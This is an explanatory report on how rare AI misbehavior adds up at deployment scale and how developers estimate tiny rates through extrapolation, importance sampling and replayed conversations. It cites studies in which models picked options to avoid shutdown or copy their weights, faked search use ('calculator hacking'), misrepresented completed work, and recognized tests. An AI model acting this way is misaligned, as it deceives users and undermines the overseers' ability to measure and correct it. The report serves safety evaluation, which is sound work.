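# Arithmetic of rare AI misbehavior at deployment scale

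## How a rare behavior becomes a daily event

In AI safety, the argument from scale is that a behavior can be extremely rare per use and still happen every day. It mostly concerns large language models, programs that reply to text with text and increasingly operate other software. Suppose such a model does something unwanted once in a million uses. A company that serves billions of uses a day will then have thousands of cases daily, even though someone who tries the model a few thousand times will very probably never see one.

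For developers, this is first a testing problem. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contrasts evaluations run on thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries every day. Its example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of attempts during testing but works after perhaps a million attempts by the public. From here on, this report uses "misbehavior" to mean an action by an AI system that its developer and its user did not authorize and would object to. A jailbreak doesn't strictly fit that definition, because the user wants the harmful answer, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

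The basic unit of use is the call, which is one request to a model and the response it returns. Typing a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, takes at least one call, and may take several if the model searches the web before answering. An agent run is one task that a model with tools carries out over many steps. A model repairing a program, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again, usually with a new call at each step. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it is working from). A popular model runs as many instances at once, all with the same training.

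The multiplication shows that a rare misbehavior will happen somewhere among all these calls, but it doesn't measure harm. Two and a half thousand occurrences a day could be invented footnotes or attempts to switch off a security log, and the calculation would be the same. Whether such events can add up to a catastrophe depends on further conditions, including what an instance can do, how long it continues and how much damage one incident causes.

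### The expected count

Let N be the exposure, meaning the number of calls in which a given misbehavior could occur, and let p be the rate, the probability of the misbehavior per call. The expected count is the average number of occurrences over a stated period:

expected count = N × p

If we record a 1 for each call in which the behavior occurs and a 0 for every other call, each entry has an average value of p. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the total of N entries averages N × p.

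This derivation holds even if the calls are not independent or have different failure rates. If one bad software update made ten thousand instances fail together, the average number of failures would still be N × p, but the failures would come in clusters. How much clustering changes the risk is a large question about shared causes. When rates differ between calls, p is their average over the traffic, and a small class of unusual calls may account for nearly all of that average.

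The standard example uses ChatGPT. In July 2025 users sent it 2.5 billion prompts a day, about 330 million of them from the United States, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*, which traces the figure to the news site Axios and adds that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to The Verge. Take each prompt as one call and assume a misbehavior with a rate of one in a million per call. Then:

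2,500,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2,500 occurrences a day

At 2,500 occurrences a day, the total over 365 days is 912,500. The message volume in this example is a reported figure, but the rate is an assumption, a round number chosen because people say "one in a million" to mean "practically never". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* expresses the same traffic as 29,000 messages a second. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about every 35 seconds.

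### The chance of at least one

Sometimes the interesting question is whether a behavior will occur at all. This needs a different formula, and unlike the expected count it does assume independence. The probability that one call passes without the misbehavior is 1 − p. The probability that N independent calls all pass without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one occurrence:

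chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. So (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np), where e ≈ 2.718, and the chance of at least one occurrence is close to 1 − e^(−Np). The error is negligible at the rates in question. For a million calls at a rate of one in a million, the exact and approximate answers first differ in the seventh decimal place. In this approximation, the chance depends only on the product Np.

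The table applies both formulas to assumed rates. The first row uses the size of a modest evaluation, and the last five use ChatGPT's daily volume in July 2025.

| Calls (N) | Rate per call (p) | Expected count (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in a million | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3 | 95.0% |
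| 2.5 billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 2.5 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.25 | 22.1% |
| 2.5 billion | 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| 2.5 billion | 1 in 100 million | 25 | practically 100% |
| 2.5 billion | 1 in a million | 2,500 | practically 100% |

The first and last rows together give the argument from scale. A test of 5,000 calls would miss the behavior 199 times out of 200, but the public would encounter it 2,500 times on the first day. Estimating such a rate before release is a separate problem.

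In both of the bottom two rows, the behavior is practically certain to occur, but one model misbehaves a hundred times as often as the other. At this volume, the chance of at least one occurrence is nearly the same for any rate above roughly one in 500 million, so the expected count is a better measure for choosing between the models.

The expected count and the chance of at least one harmful output are easy to confuse, partly because they nearly coincide when Np is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument in a footnote with a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It concludes that the model would, on average, produce at least one harmful output a day, which is correct as a statement about the expected count. But the formula printed beside this conclusion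 is 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where ε is the rate and n is the number of queries. The left-hand side is the chance of at least one harmful output that day, which is 63% when ε is exactly one in a million. Read literally, the formula puts that chance at 100%. The error does not affect the paper's method, which estimates ε for a given query.

A behavior that occurs once a day on average will still be absent on about a third of days, because other days have two or more occurrences. When the number of calls N is large, the probability p per call is small, and the calls are independent, the number of occurrences follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k occurrences is then e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected count. For λ = 1, the probability is 37% for no occurrences, 37% for exactly one, and 26% for two or more. Over a year, that is about 134 days with none, 134 with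 one, and 96 with two or more.

Np is a good approximation of the probability of at least one occurrence only when Np is small. It is too high by 0.5% at Np = 0.01, by about 5% at 0.1, and by 58% at 1. Above 1, it can't be a probability at all. But the true probability never exceeds Np, whether or not the calls are independent, so someone who knows the average failure rate but not how failures cluster can still use Np as an upper bound.

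The Poisson distribution also gives a rough estimate of how much the daily count in the main example would vary. With 2,500 expected occurrences a day, the standard deviation is the square root of 2,500, or 50, so the count would fall between 2,400 and 2,600 on about 95% of days. If the company logged 300 occurrences on Monday and 9,000 on Tuesday, that would be good evidence that the calls were not failing independently.

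### How many calls there are

The figure of 2.5 billion is more than a year old, but it is unusually well supported for a number of this kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include OpenAI economists, draws on the company's records and reports a seven-day average of 2.627 billion messages a day in late June 2025. That count covers only consumer plans and excludes business, enterprise and education accounts.

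A year earlier, the same count was 451 million. The expected number of occurrences of a behavior grows in proportion to volume, even if the model doesn't change. At an assumed rate of one in a million, a behavior would have gone from 451 occurrences a day to 2,627 in those twelve months. To keep that number steady, OpenAI would have had to make the behavior almost six times rarer.

The company's most recent daily total appears to date from August 2025, when CNBC reported that messages had passed three billion a day, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. Some of the difference between that and 2.6 billion may be due to growth over the summer, and some may arise because the report covered all ChatGPT plans, including paid workplace accounts.

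After that, the public record consists mostly of user numbers. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025 and more than 800 million by OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million when it announced a funding round on March 31, 2026. At the next conference, on September 29, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman gave a figure of 1.2 billion people a week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

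The number of users gives only a rough estimate of the number of messages. Chatterji and colleagues counted 700 million weekly users sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or a little under four per user per day. Assuming today's 1.2 billion users send messages at the same rate, they would send about 4.4 billion a day, and the one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 4,400 times a day.

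The assumption could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which draws on a 0.1% sample of accounts opened since October 2025, found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which would raise the total. But Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest users consistently send more messages than those who joined later, and the service has added half a billion weekly users, which would lower it. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the total, but its *Signals individual data* (2026), a statistics page that it updated on October 26, doesn't include one. The page shows how messages divide by topic, age group and type of request, and ranks countries by messages per person.

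ChatGPT is also only one service. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month and that Meta reported more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025. It warns that these monthly figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but adds almost nothing to the exposure.

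Businesses and programmers also reach the models outside the chat window, through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. The companies report this traffic in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Tokens are a convenient unit for companies that bill by them, as Anthropic does with many of its customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute at the time of the 2025 conference and more than 15 billion by March 2026. Google's rose from 7 billion a minute (Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez*, 2025) to 32 billion a year later (ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ*, 2026), according to these press accounts of quarterly results from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

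These token totals are a poor measure of exposure because the number of calls they represent depends on the average call length. Fifteen billion tokens a minute is 21.6 trillion a day. If the average call used 500 tokens (assumed, about right for a short question and answer), that would be 43 billion calls. If it used 50,000 (also assumed, and plausible where a coding agent rereads a long history at every step), it would be 432 million. At a rate of one in a million calls, the expected count would be 43,200 a day in the first case and 432 a day in the second. Neither company gives an average call length with its token figures, so there is no way to tell which count is closer to the truth.

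Agent runs are even harder to count. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and increasingly for office work, had over 2 million weekly users in March 2026, five times as many as three months before. By June 2 it had more than 5 million, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). Each user may start one run a week or two hundred. If, purely for illustration, each of the 5 million started 20 runs a week and each run took 100 steps, Codex would take 10 billion steps a week, or 1.4 billion a day. That is more than half the number of daily prompts ChatGPT received in July 2025, with less than a hundredth as many weekly users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* gives a hint that heavy agent use does look like this. It relays a statement by OpenAI that agentic work through Codex makes up 99.8% of its weekly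 output tokens "across the company", a phrase that seems to describe OpenAI's own staff, who are hardly typical customers.

The exposure is therefore known to within a factor of about two for chat, but outsiders are guessing at the order of magnitude for API traffic and agent runs.

### From steps to runs

A rate means nothing until one knows what it is a rate of. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving at each step, and a run takes 1,000 steps. The at-least-one formula applies to the run just as it did to a day's traffic, with the number of steps in place of N:

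chance per run = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

A chance of one in a million per step has become about one in a thousand per run. If there were a million such runs a day, about a thousand of them would contain the misbehavior. Someone who took "one in a million" to mean per run would expect one case a day.

Runs of this length are no longer unusual. The program for OpenAI's 2026 developer conference includes a session on a Codex run that spent over 1,000 hours keeping a project's builds and tests passing. If the agent took one step a minute, 1,000 hours would amount to 60,000 steps. With a one-in-a-million chance of misbehavior at each step, the chance of at least one misbehavior over those steps would be 5.8%, or about one in 17.

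Rates per run also need to be converted to rates per step, because testers often report results per run and test tasks are often shorter than real ones. If a test of 20-step tasks finds misbehavior in one run in a thousand (again an assumed figure), the rate is about one in 20,000 per step. An agent with the same rate per step would misbehave in nearly 5% of its runs on a 1,000-step job. Using the test's rate of one in a thousand for that job would understate the risk almost fiftyfold.

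The calculation so far treats the steps of a run as independent, but there is good reason to think they are not. Each step starts from a context that earlier steps have filled, so an agent that has misread its instructions at step 40 is likely still to be misreading them at step 400. As a hypothetical example, if something in the context of one run in 10,000 triggers misbehavior at ten of its 1,000 steps, and no other run has any, the average rate is still one in a million per step and the expected number of bad steps is unchanged. But only one run in 10,000 is affected, compared with one in 1,000 under the formula for independent steps. Multiplying the number of steps by the rate per step therefore gives an upper bound on the risk per run. The true risk may be well below it, but each affected run then contains more misbehavior.

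Some behaviors have no rate per step. An agent can falsely report a task as finished only when it reports, which it typically does once, at the end of a run. The right exposure for that behavior is therefore the number of runs, regardless of their length.

### Which calls count

In the last example, as in every figure so far, exposure is the number of calls or runs in which a given misbehavior *could* occur. A chat without tools cannot delete a server, so such chats add nothing to the expected count of deleted servers. Multiplying the rate for that behavior by all 2.5 billion daily prompts would therefore be a mistake. Likewise, an agent with permission only to read a database adds nothing to the expected count of deleted records.

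The share of traffic relevant to a given misbehavior can be quite small. Chatterji and colleagues sorted about 1.1 million conversations by topic and found that 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. If the misbehavior is slipping an unsafe line into a user's code, it could have occurred in about 110 million consumer ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. An assumed rate of one in a million programming messages then gives 110 occurrences a day, instead of the 2,627 that the same rate gives across all messages. For harmful advice about a user's relationships, the base is smaller still, because 1.9% of messages, or about 50 million a day, concerned relationships and personal reflection. The programming figure is particularly likely to mislead if it is taken to cover all programming with language models. Chatterji and colleagues also report that such programming has grown very rapidly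 through the API, outside ChatGPT, and nobody outside the companies has a count of those calls.

A misbehavior rate should be multiplied only by the number of calls of the kind it was measured on. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it holds an administrator's password and meets an instruction that conflicts with its task, and then in one call out of 100. Suppose also that one call in 10,000 is of this sort. The rate across all traffic is then one in a million, which gives 2,500 occurrences a day on 2.5 billion daily calls. Counting only the 250,000 relevant calls, at one in 100, gives the same total. A test made up entirely of such situations would show a rate of 1%, and multiplying that by all traffic would give 25 million occurrences a day, which is 10,000 times too many.

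The two descriptions of that model, one in a million overall and one in 100 in a particular situation, give the same total but call for different responses. If the misbehavior were spread evenly over all calls, the developer could do little except retrain the model, but if it is concentrated in one kind of situation, the developer can withhold the password. Angell and colleagues draw a related distinction between which inputs provoke harmful outputs and how a model's outputs vary for the same input, and a rate averaged over all traffic combines the two.

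Exposure can also change overnight without any change to the model. At the 2026 conference, OpenAI showed that ChatGPT can now find plugins (add-ons that connect it to other software) during a conversation, according to Engadget's live coverage. A conversation that had no access to anyone's server may gain that access through the right plugin. Even if the rate of misbehavior per tool-using call stayed the same, the expected number of incidents would rise with every chat that gained a tool.

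## Estimating rates too small to see in testing

The obvious way to measure the rate of a misbehavior is to run the model many times and count how often it occurs. This works for common misbehaviors, but for very rare ones the count will usually be zero. The rate may still be above zero, but a count of zero puts a ceiling on it that is easy to calculate.

If an AI misbehaves at a rate of p per call, the chance that n independent calls all pass is, as before, very nearly e^(−np). A tester who sees no failures can rule out any p large enough to push that chance below 5%. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

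The remaining 5% accounts for luck, since one test in 20 would show no failures even if the true rate were 3/n. For 99% confidence, the ceiling is 4.6/n. If the test turns up a single failure, the 95% ceiling rises to about 4.7/n.

The table shows the ceiling on the misbehavior rate when tests of different sizes find no misbehavior. The last column multiplies that ceiling by 2.5 billion, the number of calls ChatGPT handled per day in July 2025.

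| Clean test calls | Highest rate per call not ruled out (95%) | Occurrences a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 7.5 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 75,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,500 |
| 7.5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 |

A developer therefore needs three million calls without the behavior to rule out a rate of one in a million. To be confident that the behavior would occur less than once a day across ChatGPT's traffic at that time, the developer would need 7.5 billion such calls, or three days of that traffic.

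Measuring a rate takes more trials than ruling it out. Ten failures in 10,000 calls give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within about 20% either way would take around 100 failures, and so around 100 million calls. For agents, each trial is a whole run, which may take hours. The trials also have to resemble independent draws from what users will ask. Three million calls that repeat the same 300 prompts provide a lot of evidence about those prompts but very little about others.

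### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether each response was harmful can miss differences in risk between queries. If a model refuses two requests once each, the results look identical, even if it would always refuse one and would comply with the other once in 1,000 attempts. To use this difference, researchers at Anthropic proposed measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response sampled for that query shows the behavior. They then use the highest values to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

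The highest elicitation probabilities matter most because the expected number of misbehaviors over a set of queries is the sum of those probabilities. If 999 of 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the last has one in 100, the last contributes more than 99.9% of the total. A larger set is more likely to include a query with an even higher probability, so the developer needs to know how fast the maximum grows with the number of queries.

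Elicitation probabilities are awkward to extrapolate directly, because they span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and can't exceed 1. Anthropic therefore converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, −log p is 13.8 for a probability p of one in a million and 6.9 for one in 1,000. Taking the logarithm again and changing the sign gives scores of −2.6 and −1.9. A probability of one half has a score of about 0.4. The score rises with p and can be any real number, so extending a line through the scores always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

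The forecast itself is a straight line. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top one, two in 1,000 score at least as high as the second, and so on. The researchers take the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of these fractions against them, and fit a line by ordinary least squares:

log(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries comes from extending the line to a fraction of one in 100,000, reading off the score there and converting it back into a probability.

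A simplified example uses assumed numbers and two points instead of ten. Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest has one in 10,000. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% then reduces −log p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third of its current value. The forecast is therefore about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The method can thus forecast a query that works fairly often from a test in which no query worked more than once in 10,000 attempts.

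The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. In the upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the fraction above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a language model's scores. Anthropic argues for the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as training grows, and otherwise relies on the accuracy of the forecasts.

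The first trials were about misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract the answer. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets of these queries and checked them against larger ones. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024, so the results describe models several generations old.

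When Anthropic forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all combinations of sizes, the share was 72%. A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but it is still informative for a probability that might be one in 100 or one in a billion. The misses are more worrying, because the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both of those overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside that margin must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

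Extrapolating from the top ten scores worked better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores and reading off its tail. The bell curve method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line extrapolation. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they encourage a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The typical queries, which determine the shape of the bell curve, are apparently a poor guide to the extreme ones.

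A second set of trials covered misaligned actions in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a business sets up a model for uses such as sales or medical assistance. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that it chose that option. Forecasts of this probability under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 for questions on which no tested prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, which are the questions a developer would need a forecast for.

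Anthropic also forecast what fraction of the system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option in cases where no prompt in the test set had done so. The average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell curve. However, choosing a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from taking an action such as copying one's weights to another server, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers may not match the model's behavior on more open-ended prompts.

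None of the trials extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude, and checking a larger extrapolation would have required millions of queries. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 would span more than six. Anthropic expects the method to extend to billions of queries because that requires extending the line only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. It may, but in many of the trials the errors already grew with the size of the deployment set, and a slightly wrong slope produces a larger error the further the line is extended.

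### Sampling from a less safe model

The method depends on knowing each query's elicitation probability, and measuring a small one by repetition takes many samples. For most of its misuse trials, Anthropic instead computed the probability of a particular harmful sentence. This takes only one pass, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. But the same information could appear in thousands of other wordings, which this calculation leaves out. A smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts remained useful, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed more than half the time. However, sampling full answers takes a lot of compute and can't measure probabilities much below one in 500.

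Importance sampling is a standard statistical remedy for this. The tester samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Much of its recent use on language models goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) called the general problem low-probability estimation, which means estimating how likely a model's output is to have some property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would never show it.

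ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested estimation methods on deliberately small language models, with one, two or four layers. The models always picked the most probable next token, and each method estimated how often a random input would lead to one particular token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to roughly 65,000 passes through the model, usually too few for plain sampling to find even one input that produced the target token. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that favored the target token and reweighting them, gave the best estimates.

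Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a fixed query whose answers vary, whereas ARC studied varying inputs that each had a fixed output. They estimate the query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model's answers to it are harmful. To do this, they make a less safe copy of the model using activation steering, which needs no retraining. They record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes.

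The correction works as follows. For any answer x, both models' probabilities of writing x are known. If a harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the original, it counts as one five-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimate is the average over all k sampled answers:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, q(x) is the steered model's, and h(x) is 1 if a grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the steered model gives one half the time. Of 500 samples from the steered model, about 250 are harmful. Each has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 1/5,000, so they add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would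 have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

In practice, unlike in the example, harmful answers come in many forms, each with its own weight. If the steered copy writes in a way the original almost never would, most of the weights are close to zero and a few large ones dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, and by having the copy write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the queries. With these settings, the method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

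The same paper shows how much ordinary testing misses, using 313 openly harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered each request once by always choosing the most probable next token ("greedy" sampling), 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

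The 74.0% is the share of requests for which the grader flagged at least one of 10,000 answers as harmful, so even rare grading errors could inflate it. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would count even for a perfectly safe model. The Olmo result suggests that the grader is more accurate than that. It flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests, so its false alarm rate on Olmo's answers was at most about one in 50,000, assuming the false alarms were spread evenly. Unless the grader did much worse on Llama's answers, most of the requests in Llama's 74.0% did produce a harmful answer.

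Angell and colleagues also found that a query's elicitation probability depends heavily on its wording. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. This was one of the larger increases, and picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect. Still, a developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the probability for that paraphrase by a factor of about two million.

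The remedy is to measure many wordings and use extreme value theory to forecast from all of them. The researchers used a random 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results. Importance sampling thus supplies the measurements that the straight-line method needs, though nobody has yet shown the two working together at close to the scale of a large deployment.

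Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers don't have for most leading systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the weights and reports results on ten open-weight models and two frontier models, but only for answers that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. They give formulas for extending it to reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test them, and long agent runs are harder still. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

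### Replaying real conversations

An accurate elicitation probability for one query doesn't measure how often users will send that query. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI address this using the company's own traffic. They take users' conversations with an existing model and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The procedure, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps.

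1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each known kind, have a grader model apply it to the replies, and count. The resulting rate is the forecast.
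5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

In June 2026 the researchers published results for four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, based on about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent wrongdoing, and most of the others were forms of misalignment, such as lying about the use of a tool. They left out enterprise accounts, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with file attachments. The rates are per reply, which is close to a rate per call except when the model uses tools.

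This is still plain sampling, so the limits from the start of this section apply. Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold for entirely new misbehaviors of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 replies, based on a sample of about 700,000. A behavior at that rate would occur 20 times on average in such a sample, and fewer than ten times in only one in 200 such samples. The calculation assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times, and it allows for up to ten unknown types of misbehavior. The threshold is therefore almost seven times as high as the rule of three alone would give.

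For known behaviors the floor is lower, at one in 200,000 messages according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior just too rare to measure this way could still occur 12,500 times daily. The same article gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of a million conversations would have just under a 10% chance of finding it even once.

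Within its range, the method predicts changes fairly well. Across three releases, the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing evaluation, which uses prompts that provoked misbehavior in the past, got seven right (54%). With only 13 cases, a 95% interval for the 92% runs from 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases are independent. Over all tracked categories with changes of that size, the method got the direction right 84% of the time.

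OpenAI's forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. That is far smaller than the factors of ten in Anthropic's extrapolations, but Anthropic was forecasting extremes that had not appeared in its sample, whereas most of OpenAI's categories appeared often enough to count.

Assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation. Williams and colleagues had stated in advance that they expected the simulation to beat this naive forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better when rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where its forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Those cases matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

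The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation gave a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders later found 35.2 per 100,000 in real use, about 21 times as many. The naive forecast, which was the previous model's rate of 11.0 per 100,000, would have been too low by a factor of about three. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from the previous model's, but it roughly tripled.

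To find out why, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation should have reproduced the real rates, but in several categories this one did not. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including a different system for generating the replies. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the difference in reply systems, and estimate that with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A future forecast is needed to test whether the fix was enough.

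The team also registered its revised GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It had registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and registered the new set on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and it discloses that both corrections made its method look worse.

Replaying has another advantage over purpose-built tests, which models often recognize as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the misbehavior rate measured in that test will be too low.

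Replaying is much harder for agents, because the next step depends on files, websites and other outside systems that have since changed. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. It had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool calls. On about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees, a third model trying to tell simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance.

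Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write the final replies. The resulting rates differed from those in real traffic by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Sample size again limits how rare a behavior the method can detect. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behavior has to occur in about 0.003% of replies for 100,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including it, which is consistent with the rule of three.

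The six categories most closely connected with agentic work, such as misrepresenting completed work or promising to do something in the background, had errors about 37 times as large as the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations with little tool use, so it rarely includes the situations in which these failures arise. Even the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. Outside evaluators therefore have the least evidence about the most capable systems.

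### Assumptions behind the estimates

Every estimate so far assumes that real inputs resemble the test inputs. Anthropic formally assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. People trying to misuse a model violate this assumption because they try another approach when one fails. Ordinary users also change their behavior when a product gains new tools. In OpenAI's trials, differences between old and new conversations caused less error than flaws in the simulation, but the trials covered successive versions of one chat product over a few months. Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

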